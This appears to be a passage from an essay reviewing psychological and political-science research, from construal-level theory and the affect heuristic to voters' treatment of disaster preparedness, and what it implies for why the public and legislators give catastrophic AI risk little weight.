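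This account has some tension in it, because people who avoid a warning that reminds them of their own death find it too personal, while people who can't relate it to their lives don't find it personal enough. The two reactions may occur in different people, or one person could feel a moment of fear and then dismiss the warning as science fiction. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the general psychology that Trippenbach and colleagues cite can't show which is more common among people who hear warnings about AI.

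Their evidence about AI itself is mostly circumstantial. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite years of prominent warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. This shows that a specific, recent harm attracted interest that the general danger had not, but not that fear of death or poor intuition about growth caused the difference. Their test of messages, in which extinction did worst of all the themes, doesn't establish the cause either.

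They also found no strong evidence in 2025 that public concern about extinction was growing. YouGov's polling doesn't fit well with that finding, at least for liberals, whose concern has risen sharply since 2023. This rise is hard to explain if people routinely shut out thoughts of an AI catastrophe, though someone can admit to a fear when asked and otherwise avoid thinking about it.

### The 2026 replication

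Psychologists have now tested the more basic question of whether distance itself makes people think abstractly, and on a much larger scale. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Each experiment had just under 3,000 participants, many of them students. Reviewers commented on the plan before data collection began, and the study appeared in a journal in 2026.

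The team repeated Liberman and Trope's experiment on time and Fujita and colleagues' experiment on space as closely as it could. It found no suitable earlier study for social distance or likelihood, so it adapted the same designs. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form. In the table, a positive number means that people in the distant condition chose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

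| Distance | What participants imagined | Original effect (d) | Replication effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | Living just outside their own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person doing the activities | No suitable study | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
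| Likelihood | Helping a friend move if the friend gets a job, with a 95% or a 5% chance | No suitable study | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Only distance in time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined tomorrow. With a difference this small (0.08 standard deviations), only about 53% of the "next year" group would score above the average of the "tomorrow" group. A study would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, but the median earlier study had 70.

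The result for social distance contradicted the theory, probably because of a flaw in the questionnaire. Participants read about someone similar to themselves or someone different. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, 26, who shared several of her interests, or Paul, 44, who shared none. Participants chose more abstract descriptions for the similar person. A reviewer had warned that the abstract descriptions might also sound more flattering. "Securing the house", for example, makes a person sound more responsible than "putting a key in the lock". The team asked other people to rate the descriptions, and the abstract ones were rated clearly more positive (d = 0.75), so participants had probably been describing people like themselves more kindly. Once the team allowed for this, the effect of social distance vanished (d = 0.006), while the effect of time rose slightly,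 to 0.12.

The weak results probably don't stem from participants failing to feel the difference in distance. When people from the other experiments were asked how near or far each situation felt, they rated next year as much further away than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and the gaps for the other three distances were larger still. Laboratories where people felt a bigger difference did not find bigger effects on abstraction. The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking, since telling people to think abstractly changed their scores a great deal in earlier tests (d = 1.42). But it measures only the contrast between why and how, while the theory also covers other kinds of abstraction, such as the use of broad rather than narrow categories.

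Defenders of the theory responded in 2026 with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which attributes the failure to how the laboratories carried out the project. It argues that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they were reading, some translations lost the original meaning, and some methods for creating distance were confusing or weak. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which found that distance in time makes thinking more abstract.

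Calderon and colleagues' data weaken some of these objections. About 17% of participants failed a question on what they had just read. Removing them hardly changed the results, although the confidence interval for time then included zero. Effects also did not vary noticeably between countries or between the 15 languages. The complaint about the checks on felt distance is stronger, because those ratings came from people who had not done the experiment and so can't show what its participants felt. The California study also fits the defenders' case, because it did more to make students picture the date and found a larger effect.

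The translations and checks can't explain every disappointing result. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project presented at a conference, repeated 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory with samples 2.5 times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10 (a d of about 0.2). Another commentary on the 2026 replication, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions some of its design and measurement, but urges psychologists to revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring that they have passed or failed.

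On this evidence, imagining a later date probably does make people think a little more abstractly. The effect could be close to zero or as large as the 0.28 in California, which amounts to little more than one extra abstract answer out of 25. There is no good evidence that distance in space or low likelihood has this effect. The result for likelihood matters most for AI, because doubt that a catastrophe will happen is one of the main things that make it seem distant. A friend's house move is a far smaller matter than human extinction, and none of these experiments asked about events decades away. A larger distance or a graver subject might have a stronger effect, but that would still need to be shown.

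People may well still think vaguely about an AI catastrophe just because they have few details to go on. That explanation doesn't need construal-level theory. It also suggests that a specific account of how a catastrophe could happen would make people's thinking more concrete, whether they expected one in five years or fifty.

### Whether distance lowers support for action

The political claim could still be true if people cared less about remote dangers, however they pictured them. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for climate change. Campaigners have long assumed that many people fail to act because they see climate change as a problem for other places and later generations, so they have tried to present it as a local and current one.

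Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) systematically reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little evidence for this view. Opinion polls show that most people believe climate change is happening now and near them. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably lead people to do more.

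Keller and colleagues reached a similar result from 84 studies. In experiments, making climate change feel closer sometimes increased action or support for policy, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference. Studies that found a link were often correlational, as *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025) points out, so they can't show that feeling close to the problem made people act. Someone who already cares about the climate may be quicker to notice a local flood and connect it with global warming.

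One problem is that the theory assumes the four distances go together, and they don't always. In one study that Keller and colleagues reviewed, children who wrote questions about climate change for a panel of experts tended to place its present effects in faraway countries and its future effects closer to home. Survey questions add to the confusion, because a person who thinks climate change is doing damage both locally and abroad has no good answer when asked whether its effects are mostly far away.

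People can connect climate change with a heatwave or flood they have experienced, but they have no equivalent experience of human extinction by AI. The finding that most people see climate change as near therefore tells us little about how near an AI catastrophe feels. The weak link between feeling close to a danger and acting on it is more relevant, because climate change is also a large, complicated threat that governments would have to pay to prevent. If closeness made a big difference to support for policies against such threats, the climate studies ought to have found it.

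American opinion on AI raises a similar doubt. In a poll by The Argument, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI among their top two issues. Improbability, one of the four distances, can't explain why most of them didn't rank AI that high, because they didn't think extinction was improbable. But they may have thought it was a long way off, so the poll can't rule out distance in time.

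Politicians' behaviour is just as ambiguous. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while signing bills on better-known risks, which construal-level theory could explain as concrete dangers displacing an abstract one. But he said he wanted rules based on evidence, a reason that has nothing to do with distance.

In another study in Keller and colleagues' review, participants sorted and ranked pictures related to climate change while discussing them in groups. They associated the issue most strongly with distant, abstract images, but pictures of local events stirred stronger emotions. The local pictures may have had an advantage because of those emotions, whatever their effect on how abstractly people thought.

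## The view that feeling sets the weight of a risk

If the local pictures in the climate study had an advantage because they stirred emotion, emotion could also explain the gap between people's fear of AI and their votes on it. People may weigh a danger only by how strongly they feel about it, and an AI catastrophe may stir too little feeling to compete with a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

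Psychologists call this kind of feeling "affect". *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a sense of goodness or badness, conscious or not, that arises quickly and automatically, as when someone reads the word "treasure". The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether it feels good or bad, instead of examining each separately.

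### Why people think useful technologies are safe

Dangerous technologies that do nobody any good seldom last, because governments ban them or nobody buys them. Among those that remain, the riskier ones should tend to be more useful. But when researchers ask people to rate technologies, people usually rate the ones they consider risky as useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that both ratings come from the same feeling. People might instead calmly work out a technology's overall value and report it whether asked about risk or usefulness.

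In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for calm reasoning, and the rest took as long as they liked. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings, which would be −1 if students who saw more risk always saw less benefit, and 0 if there was no such pattern. The average was −0.37 for students under time pressure and −0.12 for the others. However, the sample was small, and the difference between the groups was only borderline statistically significant when the researchers compared each student's own ratings across items.

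In the second experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts covered only risks or only benefits. One text, for example, described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its usefulness. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

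Individual reactions were much less consistent than these averages. Across all the students and technologies, the rating that the text did not mention moved in the predicted direction 34% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 22% of the time, and otherwise did not change.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The affect heuristic predicts that the unmentioned rating will change in all four rows of the table.

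| What the text said | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to think it more dangerous. The original experiment had shown signs of the same thing. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse feeling more readily than benefits do, or that people know from experience that useless technologies are rarely dangerous.

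The American participants in the replication reported their general mood, but not how the texts made them feel about each technology. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither version of the experiment shows directly that feeling connects the ratings of risk and benefit. People might infer one from the other, or they might take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Whatever the mechanism, the experiments show that information about a technology's risks changes opinions about its benefits, and vice versa.

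These results bear on the competitiveness argument, though neither experiment included AI. A legislator who hears that AI will bring investment and jobs could come to think it safer without learning anything about its safety. The replication suggests a shift of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, which might sway someone undecided but would hardly remove a serious fear of human extinction.

### Fear that does not follow the odds

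The affect heuristic is about how people judge risks, but people can judge a risk accurately and still act against that judgement. Many people fear flying but feel calm in a car, although they know a car accident is more likely. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that fear and judgement often diverge because judgement depends mainly on how likely and how bad an outcome is, while fear depends more on how vividly someone can imagine the outcome, how soon it might happen and whether they have experienced anything like it. Fear barely responds to probability, and when it conflicts with judgement, it often determines what people do.

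The hypothesis concerns emotions that people feel while they are deciding, rather than emotions they expect to feel later, such as regret over a bad investment. A voter may know that an AI takeover would be terrifying and still feel no fear while voting.

Some of the evidence comes from a card game that Antonio Damasio's research group gave to people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. After a big loss, healthy players and patients both avoided the dangerous decks, but the patients went back to them sooner and often went bankrupt, even though they understood the game and wanted to win. Before drawing from a dangerous deck, healthy players showed a change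 in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, and the patients did not.

If the missing fear caused the patients' losses, then knowing about a danger is not enough to make someone avoid it. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the brain damage could have impaired the patients' choices in some other way. They also note that the game was designed so that fear helped. If the risky decks had paid better in the long run, the fearless patients would have done better than everyone else. So even if people feel too little about an AI catastrophe to act on it, we can't infer from that how much they ought to feel.

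Other evidence comes from people without brain damage. In one study they review, people who had just read a sad newspaper article gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from causes such as floods and disease than people who had read a happy one. This supports the view that feeling affects how people judge risk, which the technology experiments could not establish.

For AI, the hypothesis implies that arguments about probability will stir little emotion. A 10% chance of human extinction is a hundred times worse than a 0.1% chance, but the two may feel much the same. The hypothesis can also explain why abstract dangers seem weak, without relying on the disputed claim that distance makes thinking abstract. People will feel little fear of an event they can't picture, even if they expect it soon.

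### Dangers people read about and dangers they experience

People learn about some risks from descriptions, such as a weather forecast or the leaflet in a box of medicine, and about others from experience, such as crossing a busy street. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that these two ways of learning can lead to very different choices.

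*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) illustrates the difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience. It uses an experiment with two decks of 50 cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Among people who saw charts of what each deck contained, 72% chose the certain $9. Among those who learned by turning over as many cards as they liked before choosing, only 24% did.

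Psychologists disagree about why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe the objection that people who take small samples often don't see the rare event at all. Someone who drew seven cards from the mixed deck with replacement would miss the blanks 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and would then be misinformed rather than careless. Barron and Ursino argue that small samples explain only part of the effect. Weber's explanation is that people give recent events the most weight, and a rare event probably hasn't happened recently, so it counts for too little.

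Either explanation applies to disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each person every year. The chance of escaping it for 20 years is 0.99 to the 20th power, so about 82% of people would never have experienced it by then, although each of them ran an 18% risk. Even after 70 years, about half would have escaped. If people rely on their own experience, most of them will worry too little. The unlucky minority may worry too much, because they give a recent disaster more weight than a 1% chance deserves.

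If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without it. When a disaster strikes people separately, as a house fire does, the 82% who escape it can learn from neighbours who didn't. An AI catastrophe would probably strike everyone together, so at the same odds there would be an 82% chance that nobody on Earth had experienced one after 20 years. Weber expects public indifference to global warming to correct itself eventually, as the damage becomes obvious, though perhaps too late. Indifference to the risk of human extinction could not be corrected this way, because nobody would be left to learn from the damage.

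Some of this research counts against the idea that people neglect AI risk because they only read about it. In laboratory experiments, people who learn about a rare event from a description tend to give it too much weight. Weber's example is childhood vaccination. Some parents refuse a particular vaccine after reading that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure from it, while doctors, who have seen thousands of children vaccinated without harm, strongly recommend it. The public also knows about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, so the experiments might lead us to expect too much fear.

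But people who use a chatbot every day also have hundreds of harmless experiences of AI to weigh against a warning. In one experiment that combined written descriptions with experience, people read that they could accept a certain loss of 1 or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds they came to prefer the gamble. Everyday use of AI could weaken a written warning in the same way. However, this is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in American liberals' concern about AI ending humanity during the three years when chatbots became ordinary tools.

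### Indifference to the number of victims

Feeling also varies little with the size of a harm. In an experiment that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993, people read that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and said how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

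A common explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a similar interpretation of people's erratic answers when researchers ask them to price public goods. The respondents in the bird study may instead have named what they usually give to a good cause. The result also may not carry over fully to human deaths.

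If indifference to numbers does carry over to AI risk, it undermines one of the main arguments for giving catastrophic AI risk special attention, which is that the harm would be so large that even a small chance of it matters a great deal. Listeners may accept this argument and still feel no worse about the death of everyone than about the death of thousands. But indifference to numbers can only explain why extinction doesn't seem far more important than smaller harms, not why people would treat it as less important than losing jobs.

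### How Germans rated 71 predictions about AI

A German survey can be used to compare extinction directly with more ordinary harms from AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people, chosen to represent the German population, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, picked at random, for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how good or bad they would be. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

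*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, compares the same 1,100 people with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The table shows six of the predictions.

| Prediction | Likelihood, public | Risk, public | Good or bad, public | Good or bad, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 | −92.1 |
| AI supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −50.6 | −66.7 |
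| AI decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 24.5 | 58.0 | −45.5 | −21.8 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 | −50.8 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −33.5 | +2.9 |
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 | −80.8 |

The public rated the destruction of humanity as a smaller personal risk than the loss of many jobs to AI, which could be reasonable because they also thought it much less likely. But in the last question, people were asked how bad each development would be if it happened. Likelihood should not have affected their answers, yet they rated the end of humanity about as bad as letting AI decide who gets hired and fired.

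Few Germans would probably hold to this view if someone pointed it out. Respondents rated the predictions one at a time, taking a median of under ten minutes for the whole survey, and most probably never saw the two predictions together. Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick, intuitive evaluations rather than careful ones. The ratings are therefore a fair guide to people's first reactions, and they suggest that extinction doesn't initially feel exceptionally bad.

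The experts rated extinction as far worse than AI in hiring, but they rated misuse by criminals as worse still. Only about 25 experts rated each prediction, so small differences in ratings mean little.

As with nuclear power, members of the public who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among the experts, at −0.30. The affect heuristic would predict this difference if people rely on general feelings when they lack detailed knowledge. Brauner and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people want their opinions to be consistent. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it can't show whether the feeling or the opinion came first.

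The researchers also estimated how strongly each rating influenced people's overall view of AI, holding the other constant. For the public, a one-point rise in perceived benefit improved the overall view by 0.70 points and a one-point rise in perceived risk worsened it by 0.36, so benefits counted about twice as much as risks. For the experts, the figures were 0.62 and 0.20, so benefits counted about three times as much.

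This may not help people who argue against safety rules by promising economic gains, because the German public saw few gains from AI. On average, they rated the 71 developments as slightly useless (−5.2) and clearly risky (34.7). They thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs and unlikely to create many (−30.5), and a promise of jobs can't outweigh a risk for people who don't believe the promise. When asked what AI governance should mainly aim for, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

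The likelihood of a development was not significantly related to how risky the public thought it was. That fits the claim that feelings about risk barely respond to probability, though some people may have taken the risk question to be about how risky the development would be if it happened. The ratings are at least two years old and come from one country.

### Americans dislike AI but seldom vote on it

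The affect heuristic predicts that people who like AI will see less danger in it than people who dislike it. If people's liking for AI explained why catastrophic AI risk carries little political weight, that risk should carry more weight as AI becomes unpopular. The United States in 2026 provides a rough test, because most Americans said AI was bad for society, according to ABC News.

The prediction was partly right, since most adults in the Quinnipiac poll were also concerned about AI threatening human survival. But very few voters in the polls by The Argument and Cygnal treated AI as a deciding issue. Feeling can help explain what Americans think of AI, but their dislike of it has not made it an issue they vote on.

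Someone who believes in risk as feelings could reply that people can dislike AI, as they dislike junk mail, without feeling the dread that makes people act. The distinction is reasonable, but these polls didn't measure dread. If the only evidence that voters feel little dread is that they don't vote on AI, the explanation is circular. A proper test would measure emotions separately, as Damasio's group did with skin conductance, and then check whether they predicted people's votes.

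Research on dread suggests that AI would frighten people. Weber describes surveys in which people most dread hazards that they feel unable to control and that could kill many at once, such as nuclear accidents. People also worry about hazards that are new and poorly understood. Weber thought climate change stirred little dread partly because it seems gradual and controllable. AI is new, and in most accounts an AI catastrophe would be sudden or uncontrollable. The work on experience, however, implies that people would not dread it. Both could be right at different times, since people might feel dread when a pollster's question brings a frightening picture to mind, but not in ordinary life, where nothing reminds them of it. Researchers haven't tested this for AI.

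Weber also suggests that people have a limited capacity for worry. In one experiment, a forecast of bad weather made Argentine farmers more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. American voters in 2026 had the cost of living and a war with Iran to worry about, which may have left less room for AI. A limited capacity for worry would explain low salience better than the affect heuristic does, because people could then fear AI and still rank it low. But a question that lets voters name only two issues would produce the same result even if they could worry about any number of them.

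Weber found that farmers who were worried about global warming in the early 1990s usually took one precaution, such as irrigating their land, and then stopped, as though a single step had relieved the worry. If politicians behave the same way, passing a modest disclosure law could make them less willing to pass stricter rules. California doesn't fit this pattern, since Governor Newsom put forward kill-switch proposals in 2026, after signing SB 53.

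Most participants in the experiments on feeling were students, online volunteers or members of the public. Lawmakers, by contrast, have staff to brief them, lobbyists trying to persuade them and elections to think about. A legislator could dread an AI catastrophe and still vote against a safety bill if voting for it would bring no reward.

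## The view that political incentives favour relief and organised interests

Politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to do things that voters notice. On this view, catastrophic AI risk carries little political weight because preventing a disaster wins few votes. If a safety law works, the disaster doesn't happen, and the legislator who wrote the law has nothing to show voters. If a company leaves the state because of the law, an opponent can show its empty office in a campaign advertisement. The companies the law would regulate can also pay people to follow every amendment, which few ordinary voters will do themselves.

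Nobody can observe how voters treat a government that has prevented an AI catastrophe, so the best evidence comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters. Political scientists who study them distinguish relief, which helps people after a disaster, from preparedness, the spending or rules adopted beforehand to reduce the harm.

### What American voters rewarded between 1988 and 2004

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections in counties across almost the whole United States. They added up the relief and preparedness money each county received in the three years before an election. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

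Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because counties that often flood may also differ from others in wealth or politics. They removed the effects of anything that influenced the whole country in a given election, such as an unpopular president. They also controlled for the damage each county had suffered. They controlled for its vote in the previous election because presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported their party.

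Voters rewarded relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reviews several other studies in which voters rewarded incumbents for securing aid, declaring disasters promptly and visibly leading the response.

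Federal spending over the same period moved in the direction these rewards would encourage. The table gives Healy and Malhotra's figures per person for the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out a firefighting grant programme that grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and was mostly about terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per $1 of relief |
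|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.03 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $0.05 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.01 |

Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the change came partly because critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

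Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a county receiving 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so a 1% increase is $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37. Because flood defences keep working after one cycle, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

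The $15 is a rough estimate. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% figure alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. Governments also tend to pay for the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably save less than the average one. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15. Even at the lowest of these figures, the government was passing up a good investment.

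Why voters ignored preparedness is less clear. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward it even when a president started and finished a project within one term, so confusion about who deserved the credit can't be the main reason. Voters also didn't respond more to money spent just before an election. They rewarded relief given directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This could explain why they ignored preparedness, which mostly protects whole communities. But only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded spending they received personally.

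Publicity might help the governing party win votes for spending on preparedness. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra regard this as only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is an exception to the tendency of voters to reward relief. The federal government sent over $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections, perhaps because people remembered the botched rescue.

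Like a flood defence, an AI safety law protects everyone a little, and nobody can claim a personal share of the benefit. But taxpayers pay for flood defences, while AI companies pay most of the cost of complying with a safety law. Voters should therefore find AI rules easier to support than flood defences, unless they expect the cost to reach them through lost jobs or investment.

### Why sensible voters might withhold credit

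Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which elections produce too little preparedness even though voters are fully rational. Voters in the model don't know politicians' motives, but they are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than would be good for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish one who spent more.

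An example with made-up numbers shows how rational voters could end up in this position. Suppose that 30 of every 100 governors are self-serving and would build a flood wall whether or not the river needed one, because they like to give contracts to friends. The other 70 are public-spirited and would build a wall only where it was needed, which is one case in five. Voters can see whether a wall was built but can't judge whether it was needed.

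If every governor followed these inclinations, all 30 self-serving governors would build walls, along with 14 of the public-spirited ones. Of the 44 governors who built, 68% would be self-serving. A voter who sees a new wall should therefore think the governor is probably self-serving. An untried challenger has only a 30% chance of being self-serving, so the voter sensibly picks the challenger.

A public-spirited governor who wants a second term can foresee that voters would distrust her for building a wall, so she leaves it unbuilt even where the river needs one. Self-serving governors also hold back if they value a second term more than the contract. Since nobody builds walls, voters learn nothing about their governor from a missing one. They have no reason to vote for a change, and incumbents keep winning. Everyone knows that a fifth of rivers need a wall and don't have one, but it would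 still be sensible to distrust a governor who suddenly built one, because self-serving governors have the most to gain from building.

Voters could have the same doubt about AI rules. If a politician proposes a strict licence for AI developers, few voters could tell whether the aim is to prevent a catastrophe or to protect a large company from smaller rivals that can't afford the licence.

The example depends on suspicion as well as ignorance. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) shows what can happen without the suspicion. In its model, competent politicians know how likely the disaster is this time, while incompetent ones know only the average likelihood. Voters who judge only by results will remove a politician who lets a disaster happen, and also one who pays for protection that turns out to have been unnecessary.

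Suppose the politician believes that the disaster has probability p, and that voters would discover an unnecessary project half the time. Doing nothing loses the election with probability p. Acting loses it only if no disaster was coming and voters find out, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − p). Acting is therefore safer whenever p is above one third. If voters could never find out, acting would always be safer, and politicians would guard against even very unlikely disasters. So in this model, voters' inability to see whether a disaster was prevented encourages preparedness rather than discouraging it.

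The result changes when voters also use a politician's decision to judge competence. Suppose half of politicians are competent and act in half of all cases, while incompetent ones always act to be safe. Of every 100 politicians, 25 competent and 50 incompetent ones would act, so acting would make a politician look less able than an untried challenger. Fishman and Klunover prove that politicians facing such voters ignore their private information about the danger. Either all of them act or none do, and the model doesn't determine which. On average, voters who judge only by results get better policies.

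Experiments give some support to the idea that suspicion matters. *Who Do You Trust?* (2023) reports an economic game in which some players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. Another player, acting as leader, knew the true cost of prevention and could exaggerate it. When the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions, the other players trusted the leader less and contributed less than when the leader had nothing to gain. A dislike of paying for prevention therefore does not fully explain their lower contributions.

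If distrust is the obstacle, an independent check on whether a precaution is needed should help. Outside evaluation of AI models would provide such a check, but it was among the provisions California and New York dropped from their laws.

### Whether voters really prefer relief

Election results can't show what people want governments to do, and surveys suggest that people want more disaster preparedness than they get. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief, so preparedness got roughly 3% of the total.

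Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster does not seem to make people more supportive of preparedness. They measured exposure by asking people what had happened to their households in the past ten years, and by looking up the injuries and damage recorded in each person's home county. Neither measure predicted how much of the $100 million people allocated to preparedness or whether they would vote for a local flood-control dam. People who described themselves as patient were more supportive of both, but the differences were modest. The most patient group allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

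They then tested whether information would raise support for preparedness, which experience had not done. A randomly chosen third of respondents read that experts believe preparedness greatly reduces damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave preparedness about $5 million more than the control group's average of $44 million, an increase of about 12%, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Another third read about relief measures, and this made no difference. The preparedness information had about the same effect on Republicans and Democrats, and a larger effect on people who cared less about the environment.

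In a second experiment, everyone read that the proposed dam would reduce flood damage by about $20 million, but the price varied. Support averaged 6.3 on a ten-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million, a difference of only half a point for a sevenfold difference in price.

State legislators seem to misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed legislators and the public and found that the public cared as much about disaster preparedness as about relief. Legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, report that the legislators also wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

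Gilens and colleagues, who call preparedness "prevention", made the most direct challenge to the idea that voters don't value it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put preparedness spending first, and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose preparedness. Respondents still preferred it after reading arguments for relief. They did not find the danger of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief, which counts against explanations based on voters' suspicion that preparedness money will be misspent.

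Participants also considered a hypothetical governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending or refused to do so. Increasing preparedness spending won 3.3 times as much extra support as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for preparedness and by 1.5 for relief.

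Real votes on preparedness gave similar results, though there have been few of them. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums solely on disaster preparedness that legislators put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums that legislators put on general-election ballots over a similar period. Some of the preparedness votes came soon after a disaster, when supporters would have expected to win.

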